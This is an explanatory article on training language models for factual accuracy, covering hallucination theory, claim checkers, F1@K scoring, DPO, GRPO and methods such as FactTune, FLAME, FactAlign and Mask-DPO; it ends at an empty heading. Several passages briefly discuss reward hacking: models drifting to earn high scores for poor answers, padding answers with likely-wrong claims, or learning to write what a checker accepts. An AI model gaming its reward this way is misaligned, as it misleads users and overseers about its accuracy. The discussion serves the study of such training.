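# Training language models for factual accuracy with checked claims and verifiable rewards

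## Why accuracy needs its own training target, and how it is scored

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text to give high probability to whatever token comes next. In post-training, they adjust it further, mostly so that it follows instructions and gives answers that people like. The finished model answers many factual questions correctly, but it also produces fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as confident answers that are not true.

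Several research groups have tried to reduce these errors by scoring a model's answers for accuracy and then training on the score. When a question has a short, definite answer, a program can compute the score, which is called a verifiable reward. For answers that run to paragraphs, researchers usually use a claim checker, an automatic pipeline that splits the answer into claims (single checkable statements), finds evidence on each claim, and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Researchers train on accuracy directly because of what the two ordinary training stages reward.

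### Next-token prediction

Pretraining minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the training text, so the loss is high for text the model treated as nearly impossible. A more accurate model can therefore have a higher loss. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" (the answer is Paris). One model almost always continues with "idk, probably Paris?" and is almost always correct. A second model spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica. The second can have the lower loss because it gives some probability to more of the wordings that might appear in the training text.

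Suppose the training text words the answer differently. The first model might have given that wording a probability of one in a billion, for a loss of 20.7, and the second a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9. (These probabilities are invented, but any similar pair would lead to the same conclusion.) The second model is the better predictor, even though it will sometimes name the wrong city.

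A model trained to imitate text also learns to repeat popular errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. It is useful for the model to know that the misconception exists, but faithful imitation would lead it to assert the misconception roughly half the time, which nobody wants.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument that cleaner training text would not cure this problem, at least for rare facts. As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

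Their argument compares producing text with an easier job, sorting text into valid and invalid. Let *V* be the set of valid strings and *E* the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. The sorting test draws half its items from the training distribution and half uniformly from *E*. Any language model can serve as a sorter: call a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and invalid otherwise. Write err for the probability that the model's own output is an error, and err_sort for the share of test items that the sorter gets wrong. Then

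$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The inequality comes from the two ways the sorter can fail. If it accepts an erroneous string, the model gives that string more than 1/|*E*| of its probability, so the model produces accepted errors at least as often as the sorter accepts them. If it rejects a valid string, the model has given too little probability to text that occurs in the data. Provided that the model puts about the right total probability on the strings above the threshold, the missing probability is on strings below it, where nearly everything is an error. The factor of two arises because each kind of failure carries half weight in the test. For birthdays the |*V*|/|*E*| term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

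The remaining term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the share of real text that falls there. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small because pretraining reduces the loss, and if δ were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down by one common factor would reduce the loss further.

Sorting must fail on rare facts such as a stranger's birthday. No pattern links the name to the date, so a sorter that has never seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this using Alan Turing's result that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) to get at least about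 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem's minimum error rate is lower, but the gap shrinks as the number of training examples grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum in this case is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

The theorem rules out only a model that is both well calibrated and free of errors, and post-training can give up calibration. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers, does arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text very badly. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already pointed out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic, so errors there have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK"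 in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, counted correctly.

Measurements on real models also show lower accuracy on rarer subjects. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies written by ChatGPT, statement by statement. Wikipedia supported about 80% of the statements about the most frequently mentioned people and 16% of those about the rarest. Rewarding accuracy in training cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned, but it may change whether the model states one anyway.

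### Human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known post-training method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so that it can score a whole answer without an answer key, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The rewards are those that best explain the raters' choices, so if raters tend to choose a polished answer with a wrong date over a plain answer with the right one, the polished answer has the higher reward.

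Raters need time to catch a wrong date, and without checking they can judge only how accurate an answer looks. Tian and colleagues cite figures from the FActScore work showing that professional fact-checkers needed around nine minutes to check one biography of a well-known person, and that checking 505 biographies cost about 2,000 US dollars.

The evidence on how preference training affects accuracy is mixed. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that standard RLHF does not focus on factuality, and they cite earlier work in which it made models less factual. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These findings may be compatible, since a rater is much more likely to recognise a conspiracy theory than a wrong graduation year. Pass-or-fail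 tests also encourage guessing, because a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one.

### Three kinds of task

The method for rewarding accuracy depends on the task. For some tasks, a program can check the answer exactly, by comparing the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running code against unit tests. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, using only rules like these, which covered answer matching, code execution and format. When the company extended R1's training to all sorts of requests, it also used neural reward models.

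Other tasks, such as writing a biography or explaining a disease, have no single right output, but the output consists largely of statements that someone could look up. Scoring these tasks means checking each claim against documents. Some requests have no agreed answer, such as those for a short story, advice on a quarrel or a judgement of taste.

Real requests mix these categories. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counted the checkable claims in GPT-4's answers to different kinds of prompt. The counts per sentence were 2.08 for biographies, 1.90 for answers to history questions, 0.92 for everyday ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and 0.03 for stories. A method that scores only checkable claims therefore has many to score in a biography, far fewer in an ordinary chat and almost none in fiction. Some assertions are also hard to split into smaller claims. One example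 from the paper is a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The sentence concerns real events, but its point would be lost if it were split.

### How a claim checker works

Claim checkers differ in detail but share three steps.

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the answer and lists the claims in it.
2. **Retrieval.** For each claim, the pipeline looks for relevant passages in a fixed collection or on the web.
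3. **Verdict.** A language model reads the claim next to the passages and labels it supported or unsupported.

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore are the three checkers that recur in the training work. Min and colleagues built FActScore for biographies. They break an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Whole sentences are too coarse to score because a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The automatic version uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to split the answer. It then retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true or false given those passages. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts that the model being tested did not decline. When people checked the facts by hand, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT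 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose to score biographies against Wikipedia because this pairing fits the assumptions reasonably well, and they warn against using the score where facts are nuanced or contested.

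SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), applies the idea to other subjects. It reuses FActScore's extraction prompt and adds two steps. One rewrites each claim to stand alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and the other discards claims irrelevant to the question. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that SAFE uses GPT-3.5 as its language model and Google Search for evidence.

Song and colleagues examined SAFE's claims and found several problems. Some claims were trivial ("3.2 is a number"). Others overlapped, as when SAFE split one sentence about Longwood House, a museum, into four claims that partly repeated one another. SAFE also extracted opinions and figures of speech, while its relevance step removed some claims that could be checked.

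VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning single events or states together with the details needed to identify them. The extracting model reads the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it for context, so it needs no separate step to resolve pronouns. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and judges it against up to ten results. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, and in 334 of 360 judgements they chose VeriScore's as the list with fewer unverifiable claims.

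| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Every small statement | Every small statement, rewritten to stand alone and filtered for relevance | Only events and states that a source could confirm |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

In all three, "unsupported" is a wider category than "false". When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 55% of them and contradicted 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, often because the results didn't mention some part of the claim. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. A model trained on such labels therefore learns to avoid claims that are hard to find evidence for, as well as false ones. The labels also vary with the search tool and the judge model.

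### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let *T* be the number of claims that the checker extracts from an answer and *S* the number that it finds supported. Factual precision is the supported share:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

For long answers, the hallucination rate is 1 − *P*, the share of claims that the checker marks as wrong. For short questions, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for the share of questions that a model answers wrongly.

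Precision alone is easy to satisfy, since a model can state one safe fact and stop. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also measure recall against a budget of *K* claims, the number that a full answer should contain, and combine the two in a harmonic mean:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad\qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

When *S* is zero, F1@K is zero too. The count *S* also has a name of its own, the detail level.

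Here is an invented example of a biography: "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951. He is a cellist. He studied at the Juilliard School and graduated from Harvard. His tone is like warm honey." Every checkable claim in it is true except the birth year, which should be 1955.

FActScore would list six statements: born in Paris, born in 1951, cellist, Juilliard, Harvard, honey. Four have support, so *P* is 4/6, or 0.67. FActScore doesn't measure recall. SAFE would start with the same six statements, and if its relevance step keeps the one about honey, precision is again 0.67. With a budget of *K* = 8, recall is 4/8, or 0.50, and F1@8 is 0.57. VeriScore would skip the honey and would probably treat the birth as one event with a place and a date, so one wrong part makes the whole claim unsupported. Three of the remaining four claims are then supported, which gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of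 3/8 (about 0.38) and an F1@8 of 0.50. In this case, the same four sentences score higher on precision under VeriScore than under SAFE, but lower on F1.

The choice of *K* matters as much. *HalluLens* reports that, on SAFE, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score was 95.0 when *K* was 64 claims and 66.4 when it was 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64 because it gave fewer supported claims. Researchers also set *K* differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce in a given domain, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, and *FactAlign* (2024) fixes *K* at 100. F1 scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking *K*.

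Training a model on F1@K, or on precision alone, would give it incentives that don't quite match what a reader wants. When *S* is below *K*, F1@K reduces to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. For the biography above, as SAFE would score it, that threshold is 0.29, so a model could gain by adding a claim that is more likely wrong than right. Under precision alone, the threshold is the current precision, 0.67, and the model would gain by dropping every claim except its safest.

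### Direct preference optimization

Once answers can be scored, training needs a procedure that moves the model towards high-scoring ones. Two are in common use, and the simpler is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to replace the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. DPO needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked by raters or a claim checker.

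DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. One extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and by about 2.7 when β is 1.

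Rafailov and colleagues turn this solution around. If the ideal model follows from the reward, then the reward can be read off from the model, as β times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the start. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the need for a separate reward model and leaves this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

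Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the better answer and *y_l* the worse one, π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with each measured against its starting probability. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has made the better answer about 150 times more probable and the worse one about 150 times less probable, the loss is 0.31. For answers of a hundred tokens, this requires changing each token's probability by only about 5%. Each pair also has less effect on the model's update as the gap between its two answers widens, and Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting.

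Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even while both become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls more. The loss also doesn't depend on how good the better answer is. An answer with six of its ten claims supported beats one with five of ten, and the update then favours the whole winning text, including its four unsupported claims. Standard DPO is also an offline method, meaning that the answers are collected before training and stay the same while the model changes.

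### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works online, on answers that the model produces as it trains. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, about as large as the language model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of *G* answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer *i* is

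$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative.

Suppose that a model writes four biographies of the same person and that the reward is factual precision, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7. The differences from the mean are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, and their standard deviation is 0.122. The advantages are therefore

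| Answer | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.82 |

Training reinforces the first answer, leaves the second alone and discourages the other two, even though most of their claims are supported. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from the group.

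Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the overall size of the differences between scores. If the differences were ten times smaller, with scores of 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.69, the advantages would be exactly the same. So when a group's answers are about equally accurate, a single mistaken verdict from the claim checker can decide which of them training reinforces, and training reinforces them as strongly as if the answers differed widely in accuracy.

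The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathcal{J} = \underset{\text{prompts}}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{\text{answers } i}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{\text{tokens } t}{\text{mean}}\ \Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

The innermost average is over the tokens of one answer, the next is over the answers in its group, and the outermost is over the prompts. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. Clipping this ratio removes any gain from changing a token's probability by more than a small fraction ε in a single round.

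The last term, the drift penalty, limits how far the model ends up from where it started, whereas clipping limits the size of each step. *D* estimates the KL divergence from the reference model and equals *q* − log *q* − 1, where *q* is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability now. If training hasn't changed the probability, *q* is 1 and *D* is zero. *D* is 0.31 if training has halved the probability and 0.19 if training has doubled it.

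In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO used 64 answers per question, a β of 0.04 and about 144,000 mathematics questions. It raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. The rewards came from a trained reward model, which many later projects replaced with a program that checks the answer.

Researchers give two reasons for the drift penalty. The first is to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Rafailov and colleagues note that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a model that drifts too far can get high scores for poor answers. The second reason is to preserve what the model could already do. Chen and colleagues, who reward factual correctness, use the penalty to keep the starting model's correct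 answers probable.

Some work on mathematics no longer uses the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to give the model more room to explore, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier, also omits it. Dropping the penalty is probably less harmful in mathematics than elsewhere, because a program that compares two numbers works equally well however strange the model's reasoning becomes. A claim checker has to read the answer, and a model that drifts far enough may start writing in a style that the checker misjudges.

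## Learning from answers ranked by a claim checker: FactTune and FLAME

In November 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced FactTune, which combines a claim checker with DPO. The checker ranks a model's answers by accuracy, and DPO trains the model on the ranking. FactTune needs no human labels, and the checker runs only during training, so the finished model generates text in the usual way. Later methods use the same approach but change which answers go into the training pairs, or which parts of an answer the training rewards.

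### Two ways to score an answer

FactTune has two versions, which differ only in how they score answers. FactTune-FS uses FActScore. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking judges them against Wikipedia.

FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") consults no documents. It works in five steps.

1. GPT-3.5 lists the claims in the answer.
2. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
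3. Llama-1-7B, without any factuality training, answers the question 20 times, with some randomness.
4. A program groups equivalent answers by comparing their words, ignoring common ones such as "the".
5. The claim's score is the share of the 20 answers that fall in the largest group. The whole answer's score is the average over its claims.

If 17 of the 20 answers are "cello", two are "violin" and one is "piano", the claim scores 0.85. The score depends on the question's wording. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also be answered with "basketball", so a model that knows his instrument could still get a low score.

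Confidence can stand in for accuracy because a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but vary its answers when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Tian and colleagues rely on earlier findings that a large model's confidence in an answer is closely related to the chance that the answer is right. The signal fails when a model is consistently wrong, as it may be about a popular misconception. Another problem is that the scoring rule measures whether the 20 new answers agree with one another, but not whether they agree with the original claim. If a biography gives Ma's birth year as 1951 and all 20 new answers give 1955, the claim still scores 1. The score therefore favours an answer about things the model is confident of, even if that answer gets them wrong.

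In one comparison on biographies, Tian and colleagues found that training with claims and questions gave a precision of 84.0%, while resampling only the names and dates in the text, which takes fewer resources, gave 69.3%. Grouping the answers with GPT-3.5 instead of simple word matching gave 79.4%. They suspect word matching did better because it errs consistently in one direction, which harms a ranking less than errors in both directions.

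### From scores to training pairs

The biography data covered 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each. The medical data covered 200 common conditions, 150 for training and 50 for testing, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question. Every person and condition had a Wikipedia page.

For each prompt, FactTune compares every answer with every other and marks the higher-scoring one as better. With *m* prompts, *n* answers to each and *k* tied pairs, which it discards, this gives

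$$\text{pairs} = m\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2} - k$$

Ten biographies per subject make 45 pairs, so the 296 training subjects yield 13,320 pairs before ties are removed. The medical set has 900 training prompts with 15 pairs each, for a total of 13,500.

Before DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. FactTune uses all the sampled answers as examples, whether or not they are accurate. DPO starts from the resulting SFT model, which is therefore the natural baseline for measuring what the ranking adds.

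### Results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues compared FactTune with the SFT model, Llama-2-Chat (which Meta had trained with RLHF), and two methods that intervene during text generation. Inference-time intervention shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct statements. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers and favours words that become more likely in the later layers.

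The main comparison is with the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. On biographies, FactTune-FS had a hallucination rate (the share of claims that are wrong) of 10.5%, 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's 25.2%. On medical questions, its rate was 21.7%, 40% lower than Llama-2-Chat's 36.4%. The average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer are more informative than the rate alone.

| | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
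|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.81 | 3.75 | 10.88 | 4.50 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 10.59 | 2.94 | 12.31 | 6.88 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| Llama-2, SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

FactTune-FS was the only method that produced more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than the SFT model on both tasks. FactTune-MC usually removed some correct claims along with the wrong ones, and on medical questions with Llama-1 it added both correct and wrong claims. Compared with Llama-2-Chat, FactTune-FS wrote biographies with about two fewer correct claims, so the 58% reduction came with some loss of detail, but its medical answers had about three more correct claims.

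Gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues applied FactTune-FS to Llama-2-Chat itself. Wrong claims fell from 6.41 to 4.06 in biographies, but only from 5.50 to 5.25 in medical answers, where correct claims also fell slightly. Most people use models that have already had chat training, so these figures are probably a better guide to how the method would affect an existing assistant.

Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to rank the training answers and to grade the results, so they hired people to check some of the Llama-1 answers against Wikipedia. The checkers found that accuracy on biographies had risen from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as FActScore had measured. On medical questions, they found a rise from 66.2% to 83.8%, about two thirds of the gain FActScore had measured.

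The training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons using Llama-1, and some of the tuned biographies no longer ran in chronological order. The tuned biographies could still contain serious errors, such as a best actress Oscar nomination for Greta Gerwig for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

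### What tuning can and cannot add

These models could have learned very little from Wikipedia. A Llama model wrote every training answer from memory, and FactTune-FS used Wikipedia only to rank the answers. A complete ranking of ten biographies, including ties, takes about 27 bits to record, so the rankings for all 296 people would fit in a kilobyte. The test subjects were different people, and the rankings could not have revealed their birthplaces or careers.

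A ranking can teach a model habits, such as leaving out details it is unsure of and giving its most probable version of a fact. In a sample biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani, the SFT version of Llama-1 gave his birthplace as Mumbai, while both FactTune versions correctly gave Aden. A single sample proves little, but this is what one would expect if the model already had the right answer and didn't always produce it. If a model never produces the right answer, no training answer contains it, so DPO can't reinforce it.

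Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, examined what happens when a model is trained on facts it lacks. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is located. Before fine-tuning, they drew 170 answers from the model for each question and classed the fact as unknown if none was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

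The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and these had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the models had learned everything and their accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

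$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

*N* is the size of the dataset, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. By this formula, a model scores about 44% after learning a dataset of only known facts and about 29% after learning one of only unknown facts.

Much of the loss was on questions the model could previously answer. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had reliably answered before this training fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also spread to other types of question. For example, learning unknown locations could lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns, in general, to give answers with no basis in what it knows. *Understanding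 New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a later, related finding that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that the most useful facts to train on were those the model got right some of the time. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. FactTune depends on facts like these, because a ranking is informative only if some of the model's answers are better than others.

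This evidence supports FactTune's approach only indirectly, because it comes from one model, short answers and supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues left methods such as DPO to future work. Their results also show that supervised fine-tuning can add missing facts, but slowly and with the loss of others. After 50 passes, the model could recite every previously unknown fact in its training data.

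As a remedy, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions. Over all the test questions, right answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%.

### FLAME and the cost of ordinary alignment

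Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, gave Llama-2 7B retrieved documents so that it would write more accurate biographies to train on. Retrieval raised the biographies' factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%, but training on them made the model less accurate when it wrote without documents.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
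| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with retrieval to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Lin and colleagues think the retrieved text contained facts that were new to the model, which taught it to state unfamiliar things. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, saw a similar drop when they gave the model a reference document while it wrote the preferred answers. They suspect instead that the preferred and rejected answers may have differed in ways unrelated to accuracy, because they came from different prompts. Under either explanation, it is safer to sample both answers from the model itself with the same prompt, as FactTune does.

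Lin and colleagues then measured how ordinary alignment (training a model to follow instructions and be helpful) affects accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people (SFT), then applied DPO to pairs of answers that the model itself had ranked for helpfulness. The pretrained model, with a few examples in its prompt, had a precision of 53.1% on biographies. This fell to 44.7% after SFT and 42.3% after DPO. Over the two steps, correct claims rose from 15.3 to 24.6 per biography, while wrong claims rose from 13.5 to 35.0. Llama-2-Chat 70B had a precision of 33.2%.

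The evidence is less clear for other requests. The DPO stage lowered precision from 54.4% to 52.9% on one set of more varied factual instructions and raised it from 38.6% to 41.6% on another. Lin and colleagues report no scores for the pretrained model on these sets, so their evidence for the large fall at the SFT stage comes only from biographies.

FLAME tries to reduce this loss without making the model less helpful. It first prompts the model to sort instructions into those that need a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. It then trains the model differently on each kind.

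- **Supervised stage.** For fact-seeking instructions, FLAME replaces the human answers with ten that the pretrained model writes itself, after seeing five similar instructions with human answers as examples. The other instructions keep their human answers.
- **DPO stage.** FLAME keeps the pairs ranked for helpfulness and adds pairs ranked for accuracy, for fact-seeking instructions only. A claim checker scores several answers, and the most and least accurate form a pair, unless they differ in helpfulness by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

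Compared with the ordinary procedure, FLAME raised precision from 42.3% to 47.9% on biographies, and by six or seven points on the two varied sets. Its biographies had slightly more correct claims (25.9 rather than 24.6) and fewer wrong ones (28.5 rather than 35.0). The pretrained model's precision on biographies was still higher, at 53.1%, so FLAME recovered only part of what was lost in alignment. Its win rate against the ordinary model was 51.2% on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 instructions. Amatya and colleagues later reproduced the gain in accuracy but not the claim that helpfulness doesn't suffer.

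Other versions show why the sorting matters. When Lin and colleagues trained the ordinary SFT model on accuracy pairs alone, the win rate was 40.8%. With both kinds of pair, it was 46.8% when the accuracy pairs came from all instructions and 51.7% when they came only from fact-seeking ones. Sorting individual sentences in the same way, so that the checker would skip phrases like "Of course", lowered precision, probably because the model sorted sentences poorly.

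### Labels for single sentences

Because FactTune and FLAME rank whole answers, they also reward false sentences in the preferred answer and penalise true ones in the rejected answer. *FactAlign* adds labels for individual sentences. It uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which is related to DPO but needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each text instead of a ranked pair of texts. A sentence is good if the checker supports every claim in it, and a whole answer is good if its F1@100 is above 75%.

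In one round of training on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, adding the sentence labels raised F1@100 from 73.1% to 77.1%. Three rounds, with new answers sampled for each, raised it to 86.5%, compared with 61.7% for the starting model. Most of this gain came from longer answers. Claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, so unsupported claims per answer also rose, from roughly 15 to 28. Precision improved more with Llama-3 8B, from 71.9% to 78.5%. In the re-run by Amatya and colleagues, the released model again scored higher than its starting model.

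Mask-DPO keeps the pairs but changes the loss, which counts changes in probability only for the true sentences in the better answer and the false sentences in the worse one. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on topics not seen in training. The share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% with plain DPO and 77.5% with Mask-DPO.

The checker that produced these scores had also labelled the training data. On the same test questions, the FActScore was 19.4% before training, 23.4% with plain DPO and 25.6% with Mask-DPO. The ranking is the same, but Mask-DPO's gain is six points instead of 28. On biographies, which were not in the training data, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Wrong claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

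Gu and colleagues conclude that training changed their model's internal knowledge, rather than only bringing out existing knowledge. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from the model before and after training and kept the most accurate one. If training only made good answers more frequent, they reasoned, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. With 256 attempts, however, the original model scored 81.0% and the trained model 94.1%.

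The result can be interpreted in other ways. The gap between the two models shrank from 22.9 points with a single answer to 13.1 with 256, and it might shrink further with more attempts. The checker that picked the best answers was also used in training, so the trained model may have learned to write in a way that this checker accepts. With 16 attempts, the untrained model's best answers (73.4%) beat a single answer from the trained model (70.7%), so the untrained model could already produce many of the better answers.

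### Pairs that control for omission

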